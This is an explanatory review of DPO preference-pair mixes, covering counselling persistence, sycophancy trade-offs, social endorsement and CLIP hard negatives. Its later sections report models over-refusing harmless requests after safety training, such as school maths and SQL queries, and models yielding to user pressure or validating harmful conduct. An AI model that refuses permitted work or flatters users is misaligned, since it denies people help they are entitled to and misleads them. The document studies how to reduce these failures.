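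Selecting pairs by reward gap can unintentionally change the mix of pairs. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 pairs are excess pairs, and the selecting model ranks all of them wrongly and all of the ordinary pairs correctly. The excess pairs then have the 1,000 smallest gaps, so keeping the hardest tenth of the data would keep exactly those pairs and raise the hard-negative share from 0.1 to 1. A straight-line reward fitted to the full dataset would favour more caution, but one fitted to the selected subset would favour none. A real selecting model would not separate the pairs so neatly, but a developer who selects this way should measure the hard-negative share again afterwards.

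## How the ratio of ordinary to hard-negative pairs changes the result

In the earlier calculation, the share of hard negatives decides the outcome when the reward can only rise or fall with the amount of a behaviour, and matters much less when the reward can peak at an intermediate amount. To find out which case real models resemble, researchers have to vary the share and measure the resulting behaviour, and very few experiments do both. The most direct one trained language models to act as counsellors.

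### Too little and too much persistence

Motivational interviewing is a style of counselling for people who are considering a change, such as drinking less. Clients often argue against the change they came to discuss, which counsellors call sustain talk. One bad response is to give in, for instance by agreeing that the drinking is no problem and dropping the subject. The opposite mistake is to confront the client with arguments, warnings or instructions. A good response accepts what the client has said but keeps the change open for discussion.

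*Rolling With Resistance* (Chen, Shen and Tang, 2026) tested whether training a model against one of these failures, capitulation or confrontation, produces the good response or the opposite failure. If the wanted behaviour is pursuing the client's goal, capitulation is too little of it and confrontation is too much. A pair that rejects capitulation is then an ordinary pair, and one that rejects confrontation contains an excess negative. Chen and colleagues do not call confrontation a hard negative, and the fit is imperfect. They scored how well each response kept the goal in view, from 0 to 3, and in one of their published pairs the good response and the confrontational one both score 3. The confrontational response is excessive in how hard the counsellor pushes, which the score was designed not to measure.

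The conversations came from AnnoMI, a public collection of 133 demonstration sessions with expert labels. The researchers found 452 points where the client had just produced sustain talk, and used 298 for training and 142 for testing, with no topic in both sets. Candidate responses came from the human therapists, from a language model instructed to write good or flawed replies, and from the model under training. A second language model scored 4,909 candidates on two scales:

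- **Goal persistence:** whether the response keeps the session directed at the change the client is considering.
- **Relational attunement:** whether it reflects what the client said and respects their right to decide.

Chosen responses scored at least 2 on both persistence and attunement. Confrontational responses scored at least 2 on persistence but at most 1 on attunement, and the reverse was true of capitulating responses. The two responses in a pair differed in length by at most 15%.

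A third language model did the final evaluation. It saw the trained model's and the starting model's replies to the same client, in random order, and picked the one that better kept the goal alive. In a separate comparison, it picked the one that better respected the client's autonomy. Ties counted as half a win, so a win rate of 0.5 means no change from the starting model. The three language models came from different families, so none graded its own writing.

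### The sweep

For Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, Chen and colleagues increased confrontation's share of the rejected responses from 0 to 100% in five steps. This share corresponds to the hard-negative share, $h$.

| Confrontation share | Training pairs | Pairs against confrontation | Goal-persistence win-rate | Attunement win-rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 499 | 0 | 0.518 | 0.532 |
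| 25% | 996 | about 249 | 0.458 | 0.528 |
| 50% | 996 | about 498 | 0.423 | 0.577 |
| 75% | 996 | about 747 | 0.408 | 0.595 |
| 100% | 527 | 527 | 0.400 | 0.607 |

Goal persistence fell at every step, and attunement rose after a negligible dip. The overall trend is more reliable than the individual steps. Only the last row averages three training runs with different random seeds, and their persistence win-rates ranged from 0.380 to 0.426, a wider spread than the gap between the 50% and 100% rows. The other rows are single runs, each with a 95% interval of about ±0.08. The difference of 0.118 between the first and last rows is probably real, since its standard error is roughly 0.04 to 0.05 based on the published counts.

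The sweep also changed the amount of training, because the middle rows used about twice as many pairs as the ends and so about twice as many training updates. The 50% and 100% rows are useful to compare because they contain about the same number of pairs against confrontation. The 50% row adds nearly 500 pairs against capitulation, but its persistence win-rate is only 0.023 higher. If the effects of the two kinds of pair had been equal and opposite, the even mix would have stayed near 0.5.

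The loss of goal persistence was small in absolute terms. The average score was 2.92 on the scale from 0 to 3 both before and after training against confrontation alone, while attunement rose from 2.25 to 2.39. Chen and colleagues used direct comparisons because changes are hard to detect when scores are as close to the maximum as those for goal persistence. The trained model still nearly always kept the goal in view, but tended to do so less firmly. When a client said that he drank five or six beers over an evening, the starting model pointed out that this could still be binge drinking. The trained model told him he had made a good point. Across the test set, the share of replies with directive phrases such as "you should" fell from 31.0% to 22.1%.

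### Other starting models and other values of β

The researchers repeated the training against confrontation on two more models, with three seeds each. They also measured how often each model confronted clients or capitulated to them before this training.

| Starting model | Own replies that confront | Own replies that capitulate | Goal-persistence win-rate | Attunement win-rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
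| Qwen3-8B | 35% | 8.5% | 0.400 | 0.607 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 3% | 0.387 | 0.511 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24% | 7% | 0.377 | 0.553 |

Goal persistence fell below 0.5 in all nine runs. Attunement improved clearly on Qwen3 and slightly on Llama, but not on Qwen2.5, the model that had confronted clients most often. Persistence fell by nearly the same amount in all three models, even though their confrontation rates before training ranged from 24% to 60%. So a developer could not have predicted the loss from how often the starting model overdid confrontation.

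The loss also occurred when a different language model relabelled the Qwen3 training data, with win-rates of 0.410 for persistence and 0.584 for attunement.

The result did depend on $\beta$, the setting that controls how closely DPO keeps the model to its reference. The runs above used $\beta = 0.5$. With confrontation-only data and a single seed, Qwen3's persistence win-rate was 0.380 at both $\beta = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.3$, and 0.26 at $\beta = 0.05$. Attunement was 0.606 at the two higher values and 0.73 at the lowest. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.05 reduced persistence about as much as going from no confrontation pairs to only confrontation pairs. A ratio that gives acceptable results at one value of $\beta$ may therefore fail at another.

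### Nominal and effective ratios

Pairs against capitulation had almost no effect in these experiments. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the starting models, which rarely capitulate, so training on these pairs has almost nothing to correct. An even mix of capitulation and confrontation pairs may therefore act almost like a set of confrontation pairs alone.

A simple calculation shows how far the nominal ratio can mislead. Suppose each ordinary pair pushes the behaviour up by $u$ and each excess pair pushes it down by $d$. The pushes balance when $(1-h)u = hd$, which gives

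$$h = \frac{u}{u+d}$$

If both kinds of pair push equally hard, they cancel out when excess pairs make up 50% of the data. If an ordinary pair pushes only a tenth as hard as an excess pair, they cancel out when excess pairs make up about 9%, and an even mix pushes strongly towards less of the behaviour. The linear reward in the ibuprofen example is a special case in which an excess pair pushes harder the further its rejected answer overshoots.

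The evidence that the training effect is weak because failures are rare is more limited than the summary suggests. The researchers found only 20 usable pairs against capitulation for Qwen2.5 and 47 for Llama. These allowed only a handful of training updates, so those runs were unlikely to show an effect. Llama's persistence win-rate was 0.433, with 17 wins, 36 losses and 89 ties, which suggests a small fall rather than the expected rise. Only Qwen3, with 499 pairs, provides a fair test.

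An earlier trial used scripted negatives, which another language model had written while playing a flawed counsellor. With DPO, the model learned to rank about 80% of the training pairs correctly, but its own replies hardly changed. Its persistence win-rate was 0.482 after training against either failure. Chen and colleagues conclude that only on-policy negatives, sampled from the model itself, change what it writes. Scripted negatives do produce a gradient, since every DPO pair starts with a weight of 0.5, but much of the update may only make an already unlikely reply even less likely. However, the trial also ran for one epoch instead of three and at half the learning rate, and the researchers concluded at the time that the update was too small. Nobody has yet trained on scripted negatives at the later settings to separate these two possible causes.

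The effective ratio can differ from the nominal one for length as well. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) compared DPO's losses on preference pairs and found that it prioritised those whose chosen response was longer over those whose chosen response was shorter. A developer who balances the two kinds of pair may therefore still get a wordier model.

The log-ratio that Blank and colleagues found to predict sycophancy is also a kind of effective ratio, since it compares how common the trait is among the writers of chosen and rejected responses. It was predictive in two base models with different training pipelines. A dataset can thus push a model strongly in one direction even if no one has labelled its pairs as ordinary or excess.

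*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows in a toy model that changing the number of pairs of each kind can reverse what DPO learns, even when the underlying preferences stay the same. Three responses have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. Their probabilities are proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, where $\theta$ is the only adjustable number. Raising the probability of the first response therefore always lowers that of the second, which is the best.

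| Comparisons of responses 1 and 2 / 2 and 3 / 1 and 3 | Learned $\theta$ | Probabilities of responses 1, 2 and 3 | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 10 / 10 | −0.43 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 1.17 |
| 5 / 5 / 50 | 0.40 | 0.47, 0.21, 0.32 | 0.895 |

With equal numbers of each comparison, DPO favours the best response. With 50 comparisons between the first and third responses, it raises the first so far above the third that the best response becomes the least likely. The average reward is then worse than the 1.0 that the untrained model would get by choosing each response equally often. This reversal happens only when the model is too rigid to represent the true order, as the straight-line reward is. A more flexible model could satisfy all three comparisons at once.

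### Did the rejected responses cause the loss?

Chen and colleagues argue that the loss of persistence comes from optimising against confrontation, because pushing a client and continuing to pursue the goal often involve the same words. As evidence, they added one sentence to the starting model's instructions, asking it to reflect the client's position without arguing and to keep the session's direction open. Without any training, attunement rose to 0.81, far more than DPO achieved at $\beta = 0.5$, while the persistence win-rate was 0.447.

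The results with the prompt show that attunement can rise a lot without a comparable loss of persistence. Persistence may still have fallen, because its 95% interval runs from 0.37 to 0.53, which includes both no change and the 0.40 that resulted from DPO.

The result of fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone is harder to reconcile with their argument. This training used no rejected responses, but it lowered the persistence win-rate to 0.35, below every DPO point in the sweep, and left attunement at 0.52. The chosen responses may therefore be less persistent than the starting model's usual replies. That is plausible because a response needed a score of only 2 to qualify, and the starting model already averaged 2.92. It would also fit the argument in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that chosen responses matter most. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) reports a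 similar trade-off from fine-tuning on chosen responses alone.

But DPO against capitulation used the same pool of chosen responses, and its persistence win-rate was 0.518. The chosen responses therefore cannot be the whole explanation unless something offset their effect in that run. The rejected responses might have done so, since moving towards the chosen replies could lower persistence while moving away from replies that abandon the goal could raise it by a similar amount. Consistent with this, the evaluating model rated the replies as differing in persistence in 101 of the 142 comparisons, which split 53 to 48. Training against capitulation had apparently changed Qwen3's replies without making them more or less persistent overall, which would be surprising if the pairs had given training nothing to act on.

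Fine-tuning also probably moved the model further than DPO did at $\beta = 0.5$. Only 6 of its persistence comparisons ended in ties, compared with 24 for a DPO run against confrontation. The DPO run at $\beta = 0.05$ had 8 ties, so it may be a fairer match, and its persistence win-rate was 0.26, compared with 0.35 for fine-tuning. Ties are a crude measure of movement, but this comparison suggests that the chosen responses caused part of the drop in persistence and the rejected responses added to it. A cleaner test would use chosen responses that score as high on persistence as the starting model's own replies. If training against confrontation still lowered persistence, the rejected responses would be the likely cause.

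It is also unclear what the persistence comparison measures. Three people with counselling training scored 96 responses. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their average agreement was 0.13 for persistence and 0.42 for attunement. One coder gave high persistence scores to pushy replies, a confusion the scale was designed to avoid. The evaluating model might make the same mistake, since for the final comparisons it was told only to pick the reply that better kept the goal alive. Part of the measured loss would then be the removal of pushiness, which was the purpose of the training. Still, the model's judgements are not arbitrary, since they matched the coders' majority on 76% of the persistence comparisons that had a winner.

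### A parallel from image captions

Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) varied a similar balance with far more data in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, a study of image captions. They worked with CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image. Other researchers had trained CLIP on hard negatives, captions with a small change that makes them wrong, to try to make it more sensitive to wording. Kamath and colleagues added hard positives, captions with a small change that leaves them correct. If a caption correctly describes a cutting board as "next to" a pan, changing those words to "far from" makes a hard negative, while changing them to "near" makes a hard positive.

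Researchers suspected that training on hard negatives alone teaches a model to reject any altered caption. If every change in the training data makes a caption wrong, the model can succeed by detecting changes without learning which ones matter. When the change was a replaced word or phrase, one earlier model ranked the original caption above the hard negative 87.6% of the time, but it ranked both the original and an altered caption that was still correct above the hard negative only 48.9% of the time.

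The researchers trained CLIP on about 592,000 captions, each with one hard positive and one hard negative. They varied the weight of the hard negatives in the loss and kept the weight of the hard positives fixed. In the table, accuracy is how often both correct captions outrank the wrong one. Brittleness is how often the wrong caption ranks between the two correct ones, so lower is better. Random ranking would give 33.3% for each.

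| Weight of hard negatives | Accuracy, replaced words | Brittleness, replaced words | Accuracy, swapped words | Brittleness, swapped words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 46.8% | 23.2% | 49.6% | 21.7% |
| 0 (hard positives only) | 49.8% | 15.8% | 51.2% | 25.0% |
| 0.25 | 55.5% | 16.6% | 59.8% | 22.8% |
| 0.5 | 56.9% | 16.4% | 60.5% | 22.8% |
| 0.75 | 57.6% | 16.6% | 61.0% | 22.7% |
| 1 | 58.0% | 16.9% | 61.1% | 22.9% |
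| Hard negatives only | 55.7% | 21.0% | 60.5% | 25.1% |

Most of the gain in accuracy came from raising the weight from 0 to 0.25. Raising it from 0.25 to 1 added only 2.5 points for replaced words and 1.3 for swapped ones. Removing the hard positives affected brittleness more than any change in weight between 0.25 and 1. This resembles the result for the reward that can bend, where the model needs both kinds of evidence but their proportions matter little. In the counselling sweep, however, there was still a loss even with evenly mixed data.

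An evaluation without hard positives would have favoured the wrong ratio. The usual test compares only the original caption with the hard negative, and on that test, training on hard negatives alone scored highest for replaced words, at 73.9% against 69.0% for the equal mix.

The kind of correct caption used to balance the hard negatives also mattered. One earlier method had added free paraphrases of the caption to its hard negatives. Accuracy on replaced words barely changed, from 44.5% to 45.0%, and accuracy on swapped words fell from 61.6% to 45.4%. Kamath and colleagues think paraphrases differ too much from the original to teach a model which small changes are harmless. If this carries over to preference pairs, an ordinary pair that differs from an excess pair only in the amount of caution should work better than one on a different subject. It may not carry over, because none of these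 captions overdoes a behaviour, and a hard positive is a second correct caption, whereas the rejected answer in an ordinary pair is worse than the chosen one.

Hard positives may also matter less in other tasks. In an ablation of their text-embedding experiment, Blair and colleagues measured 79.9% accuracy on hard examples after training on both hard negatives and hard positives, 78.9% with hard negatives alone, 74.1% with hard positives alone and 71.1% with neither. Leaving out the hard positives therefore lowered accuracy by only one percentage point.

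### Sweeps over other behaviours

Outside counselling, the nearest experiments vary the number of pairs, the share of difficult examples or the mix of prompts.

Gupta, Kumar and Sinha (2026), in *BITS Pilani at SemEval-2026 Task 9*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to flag polarising posts. Missing such a post is too little flagging, and flagging a harmless one is too much. They ranked correct answers above false alarms and false alarms above misses, so a miss was always the rejected response, while a false alarm could sometimes be the chosen one. On 1,452 test posts, the number of DPO pairs had a large effect:

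| Training | Missed posts | False alarms | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 158 | 137 | 0.780 |
| Plus DPO on 330 pairs | 132 | 155 | 0.789 |
| Plus DPO on 721 pairs | 64 | 274 | 0.764 |

Macro-F1 is an average accuracy measure that weights both classes equally. The smaller set reduced total errors from 295 to 287. The larger set removed most of the misses but doubled the false alarms. Gupta and colleagues blame noise, since they made the smaller set by filtering the larger one. But noise alone would not obviously push errors so strongly in one direction, and the ranking rule explains that direction well. The experiment suggests that with lopsided pairs, the amount of training matters as much as the proportions.

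*Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) mixed examples that teach safety with examples that discourage needless refusals. It tested 1,000, 1,200 or 1,400 of the former with 600 to 1,400 of the latter, and chose 1,200 of each as the best balance. This is the closest to a recommended ratio, but it applies to one selection method and balances kinds of training example, not kinds of rejected response.

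*Safety for Whom?* (2026) used self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs, to train refusals in chosen areas. Adding harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones cut needless refusals on unfamiliar pairs from 32.9% to 4.2%. Warranted refusals also fell, but by much less, from 91.9% to 87.7%. Later checkpoints could refuse less often but behave worse on harmful requests more broadly.

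In personalisation, *Self-supervised User Profile Generation for Personalization* (2026) varied how many of eight negatives were hard, in this case near-misses, and drew the rest at random. On one classification task, accuracy was 79.8% with two hard negatives, 80.1% with four and 79.9% with six. Differences this small on a single task could easily be chance. The paper reports that on the other tasks too, the gains stop once about half the negatives are hard, and suggests that further mining adds noise because the measure of difficulty is unreliable.

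The kind of negative can matter more than how ordinary and hard pairs are mixed. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) trained reward models for answers about images. Negatives made by altering the response to the same image improved performance on an outside benchmark, while responses taken from other images lowered it below the untrained model's. Switching the training order from easy-to-hard to hard-to-easy changed the result by at most 1.4 points.

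Studies of length bias have varied the correction for length but not the ratio of ordinary to hard-negative pairs. *BA-DPO* (2026) compared several losses on human preference data in which annotators tended to favour longer answers. One existing correction, R-DPO, removed 77 to 89% of the extra length that DPO had added, but it overcorrected in pairs where length differed, leaving the model with a slight preference for the shorter response. The paper's own method learns the size of its correction from the data. On the same dataset, the learned value was 0.77 to 0.81 for a model with half a billion parameters and 0.69 to 0.71 for one with 8 billion. If the right correction for length changes with model size, the right share of overlong rejected responses may change too.

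Studies of clarifying questions and tool use have included both kinds of failure but have not compared proportions, so they don't show whether equal numbers are a good choice. *ICR* (2025) trained a search assistant with DPO on three sets of rejected examples, one each for asking overly detailed questions, stopping too soon and asking two questions at once. *When2Call* (2025) trained models to decide between calling a tool, answering directly, asking a question and saying they cannot help. It sampled the wrong choices evenly, then combined these pairs in equal numbers with a set that protects ordinary tool use.

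*It Depends* (2025) shows how a small preference set can change a model's behaviour more than intended. The paper used DPO with fewer than 1,400 chosen responses to train a model to handle ambiguous references. On questions whose meaning was clear, the model gave about as many correct responses as before, but it shifted towards asking for clarification and hedging in all five languages tested.

### Choosing a share

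The evidence favours including both kinds of pair, but a mixture is not guaranteed to work. Chen and colleagues recommend a signal against both failures, yet their own 50% mix nominally provided one and persistence still fell. A straight line between the two ends of their sweep would cross 0.5 at about 15% confrontation, but this figure means little because the interval at the 0% end runs from 0.44 to 0.60. The data are therefore also compatible with no crossing.

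An even split is therefore a reasonable starting point only when the starting model makes both errors about equally often and the rejected responses in both kinds of pair differ from the chosen responses by a similar amount. Many models make one error more often than the other, even within a single behaviour. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) found that models called tools too often in some tasks and too rarely in others. On arithmetic, Qwen3-8B made unnecessary calls in 38.2% of cases. A single ratio for the whole dataset could therefore be too high for some prompts and too low for others.

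The effect of a given share of hard negatives also depends on $\beta$, the number of updates and whether the rejected responses come from the model itself. To find a good share for a particular model, a developer would have to hold these factors and the total number of pairs constant, vary the share, and train with several seeds at each share.

The best ratio may change during training. A model that gives too many cautions needs pairs that teach it to give fewer overall, but once it gives the right number, the two kinds of pair should offset each other, so no fixed ratio suits both stages. Developers could sample new responses after each round and choose the next mix based on which error the model now makes more often, though none of these studies tested such a schedule for excess negatives.

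## When training against excess makes a model avoid the behaviour

Choosing each round's training mix by the model's more common error works only if a developer can tell when the model has gone from too much of a behaviour to too little. A drop in the behaviour isn't enough to show this, because the training was meant to reduce it.

### What counts as over-avoidance

Let $b(x)$ be how much of a behaviour the trained model shows on prompt $x$, and let $b^*(x)$ be the right amount. A model over-avoids the behaviour if training has pushed $b(x)$ below $b^*(x)$ on prompts where $b^*(x)$ is above zero.

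Suppose a model used to give five cautions whenever anyone mentioned ibuprofen. Cutting these to one for a reader with a sore knee and none for a reader who asks how to spell the word is justified, but giving none to a reader who takes a blood thinner is over-avoidance. The average number of cautions can hide this error. If these three readers need one, zero and two cautions respectively, and the model gives two, one and zero, the average is correct even though the reader at most risk gets no warning.

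If a model leaves out a needed caution and now gets the dose wrong as well, it may have lost ability in general rather than learned to avoid cautions. To show over-avoidance convincingly, a study therefore has to measure the behaviour on prompts that call for it, set a target for how much is right, and check the model's general ability. Few studies do all three. The fall in refusals through likelihood displacement doesn't count as over-avoidance, because nobody had selected the rejected refusals for being excessive.

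### Agreement with users

A model can revise its answers too readily, dropping a correct one as soon as the user objects, or not readily enough, keeping a wrong one after the user has supplied the facts. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* measured both errors before and after DPO, so it is a fairly direct test of over-avoidance.

Four small open models answered questions from TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), PopQA (obscure people and places), EX-FEVER (true-or-false claims) and AQuA (multiple-choice maths problems). When a model's first answer was correct, a simulated user proposed a wrong one and asked whether the model was sure. Switching to a wrong answer counts as yielding. When the first answer was wrong, the model received relevant facts, presented either as a plain reference or as something the user thinks. Switching to the correct answer counts as updating.

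The table gives each model's average rates before training and the number of training pairs.

| Model | Yielding | Updating, plain note | Updating, user's claim | Anti-pressure pairs | Updating pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% | 336 | 875 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% | 233 | 986 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% | 399 | 926 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% | 1,006 | 786 |

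Anti-pressure pairs train a model to keep a correct answer when the user pushes back, and updating pairs train it to correct a wrong answer when given evidence. The researchers trained each model on each set alone and on both combined. If the behaviour is revising an answer, anti-pressure pairs contain excess negatives and updating pairs are ordinary pairs. The match is imperfect because pressure without evidence never calls for revision, so the chosen response in an anti-pressure pair never shows a justified revision.

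The damage appears in some of the Llama-3.1 results but not in others. The table gives changes in percentage points on held-out questions. In the updating columns, the first number is for the plain note and the second for the user's claim.

| Test set | Yielding, anti-pressure pairs | Updating, anti-pressure pairs | Yielding, union | Updating, union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −26.6 | +0.1 / −3.0 | −20.8 | +11.9 / +11.9 |
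| PopQA | −41.9 | +9.6 / +11.3 | −46.9 | +13.5 / +20.1 |
| EX-FEVER | −32.9 | −53.7 / −48.9 | −26.4 | +0.9 / +9.7 |
| AQuA | −25.9 | −18.3 / −53.2 | +11.1 | +7.3 / −0.2 |

On EX-FEVER, training against yielding removed most of the model's tendency to correct itself when given evidence. On the questions used to build the pairs, the untrained model corrected itself 79.9% of the time when given a plain note. If the untrained model's rate on held-out questions was similar, the trained model corrected itself only about a quarter of the time. The trained model's accuracy without any feedback fell by 7.1 points on these claims, which is far too little to explain the drop. This is over-avoidance by the definition above. But on PopQA, the same training reduced yielding even more and improved updating.

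The other models' results were just as uneven. With the plain note, Llama-3.2's rate of updating fell by 18.1 points on EX-FEVER and 18.7 on AQuA. Gemma's clearest drop was 15.7 points on PopQA, when the note was presented as the user's claim. Qwen3, which had seldom yielded before anti-pressure training, yielded 4.5 to 17.4 points more often after it across all four test sets.

The researchers counted a trade-off whenever training achieved its own aim but made the other behaviour worse. For the union, they counted any result in which some measures improved and others worsened. The last row of the table shows a control in which they fine-tuned the models on the chosen responses alone.

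| Training | Anti-pressure pairs | Updating pairs | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 9 of 12 | 7 of 13 | 7 of 16 |
| Chosen responses only | 9 of 13 | 9 of 14 | 6 of 16 |

These counts somewhat overstate the problem, because they include any worsening, however small, and the researchers give no confidence intervals. For example, Llama-3.1's loss of 3.0 points on TruthfulQA counts as a trade-off, although it amounts to about two of the test's 120 questions. Only five of the nine anti-pressure trade-offs under DPO involve a loss of more than 10 points.

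Training on both sets together mostly worked. In nine of the sixteen combinations of model and test set, yielding fell and both updating measures rose. Llama-3.1 no longer collapsed on EX-FEVER, and its yielding there still fell by 26.4 points. Llama-3.2 was an exception, as its updating on EX-FEVER with the plain note fell by 24.3 points even when both sets were used. Training on updating pairs alone also affected yielding, which rose by 20.7 points for Llama-3.1 on TruthfulQA. Both kinds of pair seem to work partly by shifting a model's general readiness to change an answer.

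In the control, fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone produced about as many trade-offs as DPO did. On EX-FEVER, it reduced Llama-3.2's updating by 30.4 points, compared with 18.1 under DPO, but reduced Llama-3.1's by only 9.5 points, compared with 53.7 under DPO. A model can therefore learn over-avoidance without rejected responses, though they can apparently make it much worse.

The anti-pressure pairs probably came from questions on which the model had already kept its correct answer under pressure, so each rejected answer was one that the model hadn't given. The published rates imply that Llama-3.1 kept its correct answer on about 336 of the questions used for training, and it had 336 anti-pressure pairs. For the other three models, the two figures agree to within three. This origin would explain why Qwen3, the model with the least to correct, had the most anti-pressure pairs. It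 would also mean that only about 55 of Llama-3.1's pairs came from EX-FEVER, even though the largest loss was on that dataset.

The researchers also scored each neuron in the models by how much it contributed to the shift between the right and the wrong answer, once under pressure and once with evidence. Of the 50 highest-scoring neurons for each behaviour, 38% to 90% were the same, compared with less than 0.03% expected by chance. The average changes in internal activity also pointed in similar directions, with cosines between 0.40 and 0.84 (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated). Some of this overlap would probably appear for any two follow-up messages, because both measurements compare a model that has received a message with one that hasn't. A neutral follow-up, such as a thank-you, would have been a useful control.

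As a possible remedy, the researchers removed the shared part of the two directions before using them to steer the models. The number of settings that improved updating without increasing yielding rose from 5 to 10 out of 36. They tested this only on TruthfulQA, where a few questions can decide whether a setting qualifies.

### Endorsing what users do

Sycophancy about personal matters can't be checked against correct answers, so the target must come from another source. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a model endorses what a user has done or plans to do. The endorsement rate is the share of openly endorsing replies among those that either openly endorse or criticise the user.

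The target rate is 0.496 for general advice questions, which is the rate in replies written by people, and zero for statements of intent to cause harm. The researchers trained a separate copy of Qwen3-8B for each kind of prompt.

| Model | General advice (target 0.496) | Harmful plans (target 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.826 | 0.523 |
| DPO on inferred preferences | 0.894 | 0.084 |
| The researchers' own method | 0.489 | 0.028 |

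The middle row is a baseline that infers preferences from human replies. The researchers sampled ten replies to each prompt and had a language model label each reply's stance. In each preference pair, the chosen response had the same stance label as the human reply, and the rejected response had a different one. For harmful plans, which had no human replies, they assumed the right stance was always critical.

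The rate fell from 0.523 to 0.084 but is still above its target, so this is not an overshoot. The model trained on harmful plans might still overshoot with users whose plans are harmless, but the researchers did not test this. On general advice, the rate rose slightly, within the margin of error.

By the third pass through the data, the general-advice model ranked every training pair correctly, so the optimisation had worked. The problem may come from a shortage of critical replies. In the evaluation, only about 20 of the untrained model's 1,000 replies openly criticised the user, while about 95 openly endorsed them. If the training samples were similar, most prompts had no critical reply to prefer, even when the human had been critical.

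Another baseline in the same paper, trained with DPO to prefer neutral replies to every other kind, clearly overshot. On general advice, 9.5% of people's replies were neutral, while training raised the model's share from 3.9% to 45.4%. On harmful plans, the model's neutral share reached 96.1%, and the share of replies that took any open stance fell from 15.7% to 0.6%. The untrained model had openly criticised about 7% of these plans, so training removed nearly all of that criticism. When a user admitted to cheating on his girlfriend, the trained model told him that his feelings were valid. Because the training pairs rejected criticism as well as endorsement, they could not teach the model when criticism was right.

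In Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' own method, the model names three people affected by the user's conduct, then judges whether each of them, and the user, could accept a given reply. Replies that everyone accepts become the chosen responses. The loss is DPO plus a fine-tuning term on the chosen response, with weight $\alpha$. In tuning runs, the endorsement rate was 0.802 with plain DPO ($\alpha = 0$), 0.573 at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0.332 at $\alpha = 0.8$, compared with a human rate of 0.527. The last figure is well below the human range, so this method can overshoot too, and the fine-tuning term seems to be the cause.

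The endorsement rate can fall even when the model endorses more often. With the chosen settings, open endorsements on general advice rose from about 95 to 137 per 1,000 prompts and open criticism rose from about 20 to 145, so the model had learned to criticise without becoming reluctant to endorse.

### Refusals that spread to harmless requests

Refusal fits the same pattern if complying with a harmful request counts as too much helpfulness and refusing a harmless one as too little. A model that starts refusing harmless requests after safety training is then over-avoiding. This is an interpretation, and the studies below don't describe their results this way. None of them trained on preference pairs, so they show how avoidance spreads from one prompt to another, but not how an excess negative affects a model.

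Over-refusal is common in released models, though its rate depends heavily on the test. In *Please refuse to answer me!*, Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested three models on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as asking how to kill someone in a video game. On the automatically generated OR-Bench, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 67.2% of these requests, Gemma-2-9B 78.7% and Qwen3-8B 30.6%. On the harmless part of XSTest, a smaller set written by hand, they refused 5.2%, 17.6% and 4.0% respectively. All three refused over 99% of malicious requests on average.

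In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) traced the problem to harmless wording in harmful requests. Training data might pair a refusal with a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents. The model should learn to refuse because of the theft, but it can also associate refusal with filing cabinets or with the phrase "explain the steps to". The researchers call these harmless cues refusal triggers.

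In a test of this, GPT-4o removed the harmful intent from each training request and kept the rest, so that the example became a request about retrieving documents "legally and securely". Before training, a Llama-3 model that other developers had modified to stop refusing requests refused 3.6% of these cleaned-up requests. After supervised fine-tuning on refusals alone, it refused all of them. When the training also gave weight to ordinary requests, it refused 71.4% of the cleaned-up requests and 45.4% of looser rewrites that dropped some of the original details. The closer a harmless request was to the harmful one, the more likely the model was to refuse it.

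The next table shows how far the refusals spread in the same model under two versions of the training. One mixed the refusals with about 22,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset. The other replaced the Alpaca instructions with 248 harmless requests built from the triggers and paired with helpful answers.

| Test | Before training | With Alpaca | With trigger-matched requests |
|---|---|---|---|
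| Koala (general requests), refused | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| GSM8K (school maths), refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| SQL (database queries), refused | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| OR-Bench, hard subset, refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| SorryBench (harmful requests), not refused | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

A model that refuses 95.8% of school maths problems has learned little about harm. The matched requests removed most of these refusals, but the model then answered a few more harmful requests. It also still refused over half of the hard look-alikes, which are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The researchers detected refusals by looking for standard phrases, which can miss polite evasions and miscount partial answers.

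When Xue and colleagues replaced fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on a rule-based reward, the refusals spread less to unrelated prompts. With Alpaca included in the training data, the model refused no maths problems and 6.7% of general requests, but 98.5% of the hard look-alikes.

### Why refusal spreads

A small training step gives the basic reason. If fine-tuning raises the log-probability of a refusal $y$ to a harmful prompt $x$, with learning rate $\eta$, then its effect on another prompt $x'$ is approximately

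$$\text{change in } \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x') = \eta\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x')\cdot\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

The refusal becomes more likely on $x'$ whenever the two gradients point in similar directions. Likelihood displacement also depends on how two gradients align, but those gradients belong to two responses to the same prompt.

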